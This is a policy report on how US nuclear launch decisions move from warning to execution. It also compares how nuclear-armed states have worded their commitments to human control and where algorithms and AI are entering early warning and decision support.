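# What Counts as a Human Decision to Use Nuclear Weapons

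## How does a decision to use nuclear weapons travel from warning to launch?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in practically all of them one leader appears to hold the authority to order their use, as Wellerstein observed in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). That leader relies on satellites, radars and warning crews to detect incoming missiles, and on command posts, codes and launch crews to carry out an order. These are all parts of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a leader gets warning, decides, and directs nuclear forces.

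Nuclear-armed states say that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but no agreed text sets out what that human has to do. People disagree about whether an officer who passes an algorithm's recommendation to a decision-maker is exercising judgment, how far below the head of state the requirement for a human should reach, and which actions are "critical" enough for the promise to cover. These disputes concern particular steps in the chain from warning to launch. The United States is the best case for studying those steps because, as Wellerstein points out, it has released more doctrine and testimony than any other nuclear power. Much of the procedure is still secret, and public accounts rely heavily on a few former insiders.

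### One case: Russian missiles in flight

The fastest route from warning to launch is called launch on warning: firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead lands. US planners designed a procedure for it in the 1960s, when Soviet missiles began to threaten American command posts and, soon after, American missiles in their silos. It became workable in the early 1970s, once new satellites could detect a launch anywhere in the Soviet Union or China within a minute of lift-off.

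*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives the most detailed public timeline. Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman missile launch officer in Montana in 1973, and the National Security Archive, in *The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. Others have used his timings. The fullest recent account, *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), takes several of its timings from him, so the agreement between the two on those is not independent confirmation. Knight-Boyle has her own evidence on procedure, from interviews with a former commander of the nuclear forces and a former Pentagon planner.

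The early action takes place wherever the President is and at three headquarters. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, watches for attacks. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), in Nebraska, is responsible for the nuclear forces. The National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, turns a President's decision into a launch order. The table follows Blair's timeline, counted from when Russia launches intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from its own territory.

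| Minutes after launch | Who acts | What they receive | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM | Infrared satellite data | How confident they are in the threat: no, medium or high confidence |
| 4–9 | The two commanders and the war room's duty officer | The crews' confidence report | Whether to call the President, and which advisers to bring in |
| 9–10 | Duty officer, with STRATCOM's commander or deputy | The threat picture and the prepared strike options | What to recommend |
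| 10–17 | President | The briefing, then radar updates | Which option to order, or none |
| 17–17.5 | War room | The President's choice and identity code | Whether the code is correct |
| 18–20 | War room | The authenticated choice | Nothing of substance; it writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews | The order | Whether its codes match their own |

The first American missiles leave their silos at about minute 22 and the last at about minute 27, just as Russian warheads begin to land.

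### Warning and assessment

A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and the plume is hot enough for infrared satellites to detect almost at once. The crews who receive the data have about three minutes to report their confidence. Their report begins the attack assessment, a judgment based on sensor data about whether an attack is under way, how large it is and what its targets are.

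Satellite data alone is not supposed to establish that an attack is under way. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, lists several checks against false warning. Human analysts interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, must confirm the event. A conference then convenes to consider the sensor data alongside whatever else is known.

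Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with the timing of the President's first briefing. The early-warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would detect an ICBM only about ten minutes into its flight, and on Blair's timeline the President has already been briefed by then. Perhaps satellite data is enough to prompt the first call to the President, and the two-source rule applies to the firmer assessment that follows. No public source settles this. The rule also doesn't bind the President, who could, as Knight-Boyle notes, order a launch before any radar data arrives.

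### The conference and the briefing

The war room's duty officer is a one-star general or admiral, or sometimes a colonel standing in. Retired General Robert Kehler, who once commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that an emergency conference normally starts with staff trying to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and eventually somebody asks for the President. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer or the STRATCOM commander would probably skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the President. Formally, the war room contacts the White House Military Office, which puts the President on a secure line. Blair adds that a STRATCOM commander who has a good rapport with the President might call the President's cell phone instead.

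Accounts differ on who briefs the president. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) assigns the briefing to the head of STRATCOM, and Knight-Boyle also expects it to come from STRATCOM. Blair's 2020 timeline assigns it to the duty officer, with STRATCOM as backup. The briefer has about a minute, or only thirty seconds in some high-threat situations, to describe the threat, the strike options and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and to make a recommendation.

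The Vice President, the Secretaries of Defense and State, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers join the call if they can connect in time. They listen unless the President asks for their views. According to Blair, some advisers failed to connect during exercises and real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, and occasionally none connected, which left the President alone with the head of STRATCOM.

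Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that once the President wants to discuss nuclear strike options, the duty officer opens a "nuclear decision conference" separate from the emergency conference. The purpose of the decision conference is to select an option, authenticate the President's order and pass it on.

### From choice to launch

A military aide stays near the President at all times with a briefcase, the "football", that holds simplified versions of the prepared strike options. (Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment among its contents, while Blair wrote that it carries war plans and no communications gear.) The President may pick an option, or order nothing and wait for the warheads to land. The President may also ask STRATCOM to draw up a new option, but planners can do that quickly only for a small number of weapons, and lawyers still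 have to review the result. In a thirty-minute attack, the realistic choice is between the prepared options and waiting.

To give the order, the President reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code only proves the President's identity. The military keeps the codes that authenticate a launch order and unlock the weapons.

The war room then composes an Emergency Action Message, the coded order for US nuclear crews to carry out a chosen strike option. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the option, the launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes. Knight-Boyle estimates that composing it takes as little as one minute, while Blair's timeline gives about two.

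Accounts differ on where the message goes next, which affects how many people it passes through before launch. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the President's order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM implements it. Blair says the war room transmits the message directly to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and STRATCOM receives it at the same time. If he is right, the STRATCOM commander can advise before the order but has almost no opportunity to stop it afterwards. The two accounts may describe different circumstances, since STRATCOM can take over when an attack disables the Pentagon.

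A Minuteman crew consists of two officers in an underground capsule. They open a safe, compare the message's authentication codes with codes on a sealed card, enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Blair and his crewmate practised this so often that they could finish within one to two minutes of receiving the order. The crew does not choose the targets and receives no explanation for the order, and voting rules among crews limit the effect of one crew's refusal. Blair points out that matching codes show only that somebody with access to the military's codes sent the message, not that the President gave the order.

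Submarines take longer. They rise to launch depth and spin up their missiles' guidance systems, and the first missile leaves roughly fifteen minutes after the order. Bombers would need eight hours or more to reach their launch points. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch.

### The time budget

A land-based missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from a submarine near the US coast might take half that, and Blair gives a range of ten to fifteen minutes.

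Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, puts the American launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. If an incoming missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning, assessment, conference and decision. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the President gets less than ten minutes of this. Blair says roughly six, the same number Ronald Reagan gave in his memoirs.

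An incoming submarine-launched missile leaves barely enough time to decide and launch before it lands. In Blair's timeline, the first ICBM leaves its silo about four and a half minutes after the President decides. If the incoming missile's flight takes fifteen minutes, the President has to decide by about ten and a half minutes into it, when the first briefing in the land-based case has only just ended. If the flight takes ten minutes, the warhead lands as the briefing finishes. Blair concluded that a close-in submarine attack would rule out launch on warning. Cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might give no warning before the first detonation.

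### When there are hours or days

Most imaginable decisions about nuclear use would not have to be made in minutes. Chambers and colleagues distinguish decisions that must be made in minutes from those that allow hours or a few days. They consider a massive Russian strike on US nuclear forces the least likely of the extreme situations they examine, though the most consequential. After a limited attack, or nuclear use in a regional war, the President could wait, because submarines on patrol would survive and most of the ICBMs might too. The National Security Council could then discuss the decision, and there would be time to revise the options.

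The President might also start the conversation. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the President from cases in which the President wakes the military. In the second case, no missile is on its way, and General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that people in the war room would likely ask questions and convene advisers before doing anything else.

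Accounts differ on how strongly the fast procedure pushes toward launch. Chambers and colleagues say that officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, rather than moving straight from warning to firing. In their account, a launch is possible but not the default, and US policy has long been not to rely on launching under warning. Blair thought the procedure turned people at every level into near-automatons, and he quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the system was built to drive the President invariably toward launching under attack. These accounts could both be accurate, since Chambers and colleagues are describing policy and the design of the process, while Butler and Blair are describing what it was like to operate. Chambers and colleagues also report that officials have rewritten the conference scripts to be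 more conversational and "less interrogative", which suggests that the complaint about pressure had some basis.

### Who is in the chain, and who is not

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. This principle, called sole authority, grew out of practice. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that no further atomic bombing take place without his express authority. The National Security Council adopted it as policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Its usual legal basis is the President's constitutional role as commander in chief.

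Despite the President's sole authority, others have at times been able to order a nuclear strike. Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised senior officers in advance to order nuclear strikes if an enemy had struck and the officers could not reach the country's leaders. Bill Clinton's administration withdrew these arrangements around 1993. If a President dies or cannot serve, the authority passes down the line of succession.

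Congress has no part in the procedure. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises and helps authenticate the order, but General Mark Milley, then the Chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service says military leaders who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to consult the President and get it changed than to refuse it.

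The Secretary of Defense's role is disputed. William Perry, who held the office in the 1990s, has confirmed that it is advisory. Yet laws of 1958 and 1986 appear to put the Secretary between the President and the commanders, which for years reassured people who worried about an unstable President. The 1986 law, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, prescribes that route unless the President directs otherwise, and Blair presumed that this exception explains why the launch procedure skips the Secretary. Wellerstein accepts Perry's and Blair's testimony but calls the matter "still somewhat hazy", partly because published doctrine has used the phrase "National Command Authority" in ways that seem to elevate the Secretary. The confusion persists in Saltini and colleagues, who define the phrase as the President and the Secretary of Defense.

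The testimony of Perry and Blair seems to be the stronger evidence, because the exact presidential directives are classified and the statute allows for them.

Some lawyers and scholars want the Secretary to confirm that a first-use order really came from the President, a plan Blair attributes to Betts and Waxman. The current procedure does not include this step.

### The five functions

US doctrine sorts the work of the chain into five functions, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out their definitions:

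- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning is the development and modification of plans for using them.
- Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and sharing of information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that precede use.
- Force direction is the implementation of decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable.

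In the Russian missile case, the warning crews do situation monitoring, the conference is part of decision-making, and the war room and launch crews carry out force direction. Planners did their work long before. "Decision-making" here includes the President's choice and the assessment and consultation around it. Force direction includes stopping an operation as well as starting one.

Doctrine also distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of the President's authority, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it. Saltini and colleagues cite estimates that NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems, most of which also serve conventional operations.

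### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe single actions better than whole chains. A human is in the loop at launch because no order goes out until the President has chosen an option and authenticated. Saltini and colleagues describe warning software that automatically classifies and escalates alerts when the data cross preset thresholds. Officers at the command centres review the alerts after they arrive, so the human role in the first escalation is closer to on the loop. A country could therefore truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop for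 launch even if software handles much of what comes earlier.

### Other nuclear states

Far less is public about other countries. Russia's system looks most like the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast, decades-old systems under a single decision-maker, and Blair writes that the Soviet Union gained the ability in the early 1980s to detect launches quickly enough to launch on warning. China's system is much simpler and has little Cold War hardware to retrofit, so new technology is easier to install. In Britain the Prime Minister holds the authority to use nuclear weapons, and in France the President does. Both countries rely mainly on submarines and have no missiles in silos that an attacker could destroy on the ground, so they have less reason to decide within minutes of a warning.

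## What have governments promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, or at least over the decision to use them. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that advocates arms control, collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. It has no entries for Israel or North Korea. The Association calls this "a broad but loose consensus". The collected statements date from 2022 or later, and none is a treaty.

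How loose the consensus is depends on which steps of the chain each government had in mind. Informing actions shape what the decision-maker believes or which options he or she sees. Executing actions turn the decision into a launch, or stop one. In the Russian missile case, the warning crews' confidence report and the briefing inform the President, and the war room and the missile crews execute the order. A government that promises human control over only the decision itself could still use software for both the informing and the executing actions.

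### The wording of 2022

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most of the world gave up nuclear weapons, and five states that already had them promised to work towards disarmament. Before the treaty's 2022 review meeting, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), listing steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In it, they promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

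This promise covers actions before and after the decision, but only "critical" ones. The three governments did not define that word, and what it should mean is disputed. They also did not write that a human makes the decision. A sovereign decision is a decision by a state, and the drafters presumably assumed that a president or prime minister would make it. The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, so the promise applies to automation of any kind, including older warning software.

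In the same list, the three governments promised a deliberate process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". That promise is hard to reconcile with launch on warning, which by Blair's count leaves a US President roughly six minutes. A President can always choose to wait, but one who believes that waiting means losing the land-based missiles may still feel forced to launch in those minutes.

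The US Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy, followed in October 2022. There the Biden administration promised, in all cases, to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Most of the words match the working paper. Where they differ, the American version is tighter:

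- "In the loop" means approval in advance. "Control and involvement" is vaguer, and a government could argue that an officer who can stop an automated process satisfies it.
- The American version names the President as the person who decides.
- It covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. A President can turn back bombers, hold missiles that have not left their silos, or call off later strikes. (Read literally, the promise would also forbid software that halts a strike by itself after finding a mistake, which is probably not what anybody intended.)

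However, "in the loop" poorly describes the human role in informing a decision. The Defense Department's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, describes weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets, but a warning crew selects no targets. For such a crew, the phrase could mean that an analyst must approve every alert before it moves up, or only that an officer looks at alerts after software has passed them on. The Biden administration did not say which it meant.

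### How the American sentence came about

Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, a former White House official, discussed the history on a podcast, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Before joining the White House, McGuire worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

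McGuire suggested in mid-2021 that the United States make a similar statement. He recalled that Defense Department staff found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let a machine decide. He said the line "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". Vaddi added that it went into a paragraph about unintended escalation. Vaddi also said that the British and French versions came after the Review, although the working paper came out about three months before it. He may have been thinking of when officials drafted the American text rather than when they published it.

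This history is a reason not to put too much weight on single words. The commission proposed a promise about authorising, and McGuire still describes the point that way. He says the initial decision must stay with the President, while AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex". He supposes that once nuclear weapons are flying, AI may make many decisions, possibly including some about further use. The published sentence covers far more than the initial decision, including informing, executing and terminating, "in all cases". Neither man explained how the wider wording got in, and the drafters may have thought hard about the decision to launch and much less about the information given to the President. Still, the United States published the wider wording, and American officials have repeated it since.

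### What other governments would accept

The wide version met resistance abroad. In February 2023 the United States included it in a draft political declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but by November it had removed the clause. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the explanation that Bonnie Jenkins, then Under Secretary of State for arms control, gave at the United Nations. She said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and the United States did not want it to become "a stumbling block" for countries ready to endorse the rest. It is not publicly known which countries objected.

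That same month, press reports suggested that Joe Biden would get Xi Jinping to agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. When the two leaders met, they neither reached an agreement nor set up formal talks on the subject. Lawfare offers some reasons. The two countries had barely discussed military AI before. The United States had already made the promise on its own, so it was offering China nothing new in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it.

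A year later, on 16 November 2024, the two presidents did affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This version omits the earlier references to informing, executing and terminating, which leaves it close to the commission's 2021 proposal. Vaddi considers getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting a win by the standards of US-China arms control diplomacy, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement". McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

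Governments kept the wide version in another forum, a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The "Blueprint for Action" they adopted there repeats the working paper's clause nearly word for word and calls such control "especially crucial". The Arms Control Association lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan among its supporters. Endorsing a summit text creates no legal duty, and support for these summits has since weakened. Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only about a third of the governments attending the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. Several people there told her that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly.

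### Rules inside the United States

Two American texts of late 2024 have more legal weight. In October the White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which turned the Posture Review's promise into a prohibition. It barred agencies from using AI in ways that remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing the President's decision to start or end nuclear use. Officials must follow this instruction, unlike a statement in a strategy document, but a president can withdraw it at any time.

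Congress followed in December with section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It declared it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and named three areas where the damage might occur: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Arms Control Association quotes only the beginning and end of this sentence. The full version, available on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, is broader and a little tangled.

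The words about validation concern a weak point. A Minuteman crew can check an order only by comparing its codes with the codes in the safe. If software made that comparison and an attacker fooled it, the crew would have no other way to check the order.

Section 1638 doesn't explicitly mention informing the President's decisions. Software could assess an attack, rank the options and draft the briefing without affecting anything Congress listed. The omission seems deliberate, since Congress was also encouraging AI in support roles such as combining sensor data and intelligence, according to Vaddi. He thinks Congress went further than the Review on executing decisions, because "positive human actions" could apply to every commander who carries out a decision and not just to the President.

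This is the only text on human control that a legislature has passed. But Congress labelled it a statement of policy, wrote "should" rather than "shall", and attached no penalty, so a court would probably find little in it to enforce.

### The missing words of 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the American position in its national report to the NPT review conference. As the Arms Control Association quotes the report, the United States would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. This wording omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to".

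Read literally, the change could make the promise wider or narrower. Removing "critical" widens it because minor actions are no longer excluded, but removing "all actions" narrows it because a single human somewhere in the informing process might be enough. Suppose software classified the satellite data, estimated the number of warheads and ranked the strike options, and one officer read the result to the President. A human would, in a sense, be in the loop for informing. Under the older wording, someone could at least ask whether each step was critical and who had approved it.

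The surrounding evidence doesn't suggest a change of policy, and the simplest explanation is that somebody shortened a long sentence. In October 2025, seven months earlier, an American diplomat at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms talks in Geneva, repeated the commitment to a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, and said the United States stood by its joint promise with Britain and France. (The quotation comes from a copy of the Wikipedia article *Nuclear command and control*.) The Arms Control Association, which follows this wording closely, describes the 2026 report as a reaffirmation.

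Officials sometimes shorten the American promise considerably. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human is in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". That statement covers only the decision, as does the sentence Biden agreed with Xi. The official may have meant nothing by the difference. But no American government has said which version counts, and anyone who wants to hold the United States to its promise needs to know.

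### Britain, Russia, China, India and Pakistan

The British government made its own promise in June 2022, shortly before the working paper. It said that however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Political control normally means control by elected leaders. The promise applies continuously, but it gives little guidance on what a warning officer or a submarine crew has to do.

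Russia has the most developed objection to this kind of language. In its reply to a December 2024 UN resolution on military AI, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. But it argued that international law has no clear definition of terms such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", and it opposed writing them into international agreements.

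Russia's objection has some merit. "Meaningful human control" usually refers to control in which a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, but experts disagree about the exact conditions, so a government that endorsed the phrase could not be sure what it had agreed to. However, Russia wanted the terms left out rather than defined, and it uses undefined terms itself. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. (This is an unofficial machine translation, as is the reply to the UN, so fine points of wording may be lost.) It is unclear what would count as a decisive role, or whether people could play one in a system that could also act without them. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages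 from Moscow* points out that much of the report repeats earlier Russian policy documents, so the sentence alone is not a sign of new thinking.

China's clearest statement on nuclear use is still the sentence of November 2024. In a white paper on arms control a year later, China wrote about weapons in general that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that people must keep control of the relevant systems to "prevent unauthorized actions". The first requirement is about who answers for an action, and a leader can take responsibility for something that a machine chose. The second is about preventing unauthorised actions, so it would not obviously exclude an automated action that the leadership had authorised beforehand.

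India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This could also cover decisions to move warheads or raise alert levels, because he did not limit it to decisions about use. He made no explicit promise about the information used to make those decisions.

Pakistan has endorsed the phrase that Russia rejects. In its reply to the UN resolution, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supported this principle, and urged all nuclear-armed states to adopt it. The reply made no promise about Pakistan's own weapons, though Pakistan came closer to making one when it endorsed the 2024 summit text.

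In the table, "assumed" means that a statement takes a human decision for granted without promising one, and "unclear" means that its wording could include the step but does not name it.

| Text | Informing | Deciding | Executing | Terminating | Whose commitment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | United Kingdom | None |
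| Joint working paper, July 2022 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Unclear | France, UK, US | None |
| US Posture Review, October 2022 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Yes | United States | None |
| Summit text, 2024 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Unclear | States that endorsed it | None |
| US framework, October 2024 | Critical actions | Assumed | Critical actions | Yes | US agencies | An instruction the President can withdraw |
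| Biden–Xi sentence, November 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | China, US | None |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | No | Assumed | Positive human actions | Unclear | United States | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | China | None |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | India | None |
| Pakistani reply to the UN | No | Supports the principle | No | Unclear | Pakistan | None |
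| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Russia | None |
| US NPT report, May 2026 | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes | United States | None |

Only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have clearly accepted that human control should extend to the information a leader receives, and Pakistan did so through the summit text. China and India have clearly addressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not over what leads up to it.

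### The United Nations vote

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution that went further than any of these promises. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, not just of the decision or critical actions. For the United States, that would cover all of its estimated 200-plus NC3 systems. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice and to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

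The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. These are six of the nine nuclear-armed states, and they include the three that had written the widest promise of human control. China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, did not vote against.

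The six have not necessarily given up on human control. The United States objects to the UN as the forum. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and rejected centralised global governance of the technology. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024.

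That explanation does not work for Britain and France, which neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it. They must have objected to something in the nuclear text. They plausibly objected to the scope of its demand, because control over whole systems is much more than control over critical actions, or to its call to publish national policies.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so this one had little practical effect. But the vote is good evidence of how far the promises go, because most of the nuclear powers declined when other countries asked them to turn general statements into published rules.

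### Diplomacy in 2026

Members of the NPT had a chance to reach an agreement at the treaty's conference in spring 2026, but failed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president announced on 22 May that delegates could not reach consensus on an eight-page draft. In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), a press release, the Arms Control Association attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States apparently insisted on including. AI was not the obstacle, but the statements on human control that governments had brought to New York remained national statements, which any of them can reword without asking the others.

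That September, Daryl Kimball, the Association's director, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice. He wanted them to formally commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation.

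## Where do algorithms enter the chain today?

Computers have helped to detect missile launches since the Cold War, so a promise of human control was never a promise to do without software. But the software is changing, and people use the term "AI" for programs that work in very different ways:

- A fixed-rule program follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. It takes in measurements and puts out a result, such as an alert whenever a heat source passes a set brightness. If it makes a mistake, an engineer can look for the rule responsible.
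- A machine-learning system gets its rules from examples. Engineers give it, say, thousands of recorded tracks labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and it then estimates how likely a new track is to be a missile. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses, and it is often hard to explain a particular answer.
- A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text. It takes in documents and a request, and puts out fluent prose. Sometimes it makes things up and states them as confidently as facts, which engineers call hallucination.

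Fixed-rule programs fail in situations their engineers didn't foresee, while learned systems tend to fail in situations unlike their training examples. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked what examples anyone would use to train a system for nuclear war, since there are none. He worried that such a system would perform well in peacetime, earn people's trust, and then fail in a crisis. The objection is weaker for recognising a missile, because test launches supply plenty of real tracking data, and much stronger for judging whether an attack is under way.

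### Missile warning

Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The preset alert thresholds that Saltini and colleagues describe are fixed rules.

Machine learning is entering the chain at the stage where software sorts real tracks from false ones. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such a program for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Fewer false tracks would leave warning crews more of their three minutes for the rest. The danger is that the software could label a real missile as something else. If the program only marks doubtful tracks, an officer can still look at them, but if it removes them, the officer won't see them. It is unclear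 which the program does, or whether crews now use it in live warning.

Agahi also describes two uses that remain proposals. Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. The second seems especially useful, since technical failures caused several past false alarms.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, 2026). The software would also distinguish objects flying close together and attribute events to particular actors or weapons. It would have to produce results within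 five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

The software would give each alert a confidence score, and a warning crew also has to report its own confidence. The crew would start its three minutes with the software's score already on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could make that score hard to disregard.

DIU also wants the alerts to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The results would be shown to people on a visual display and sent directly to other machines. Depending on how the buyer configured it, the same product could wait for an analyst's approval in one command centre and trigger the next step by itself in another.

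The request never mentions nuclear command, so none of this amounts to a plan for it. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which targets to use scarce interceptors on. Agahi treats it as an example of what could help nuclear warning. That is plausible, because most NC3 systems also serve conventional operations, but nobody has said publicly whether the results would reach the warning crews at NORAD. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so at that point the software had only been requested.

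Sarah Mineiro, a space consultant who argued against Scharre in the CSIS debate, said that missile-warning analytics and the certified systems for threat warning and attack assessment "all use AI". She called this a "blanket fact" but did not name a program. She was using a broad legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so some decades-old warning software might qualify. Her statement is good evidence that automated analysis is common in warning, but weaker evidence that machine learning is.

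Some newer work tries to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contract records and commanders' statements to argue that the US military is putting AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. Such software would look for signs of preparation and for equipment that an attacker could disable. A false alarm here would be harder to catch than a false missile track, because radar can eventually confirm or rule out a missile in flight but can't detect an intention to launch. The article's tone is alarmed, and its evidence shows more about what commanders want than about whether the software works.

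### Decision support and strike planning

Decision-support software sorts information, estimates outcomes or recommends options for the person who formally decides. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an article on the defence news site TWZ, collects several of his statements.

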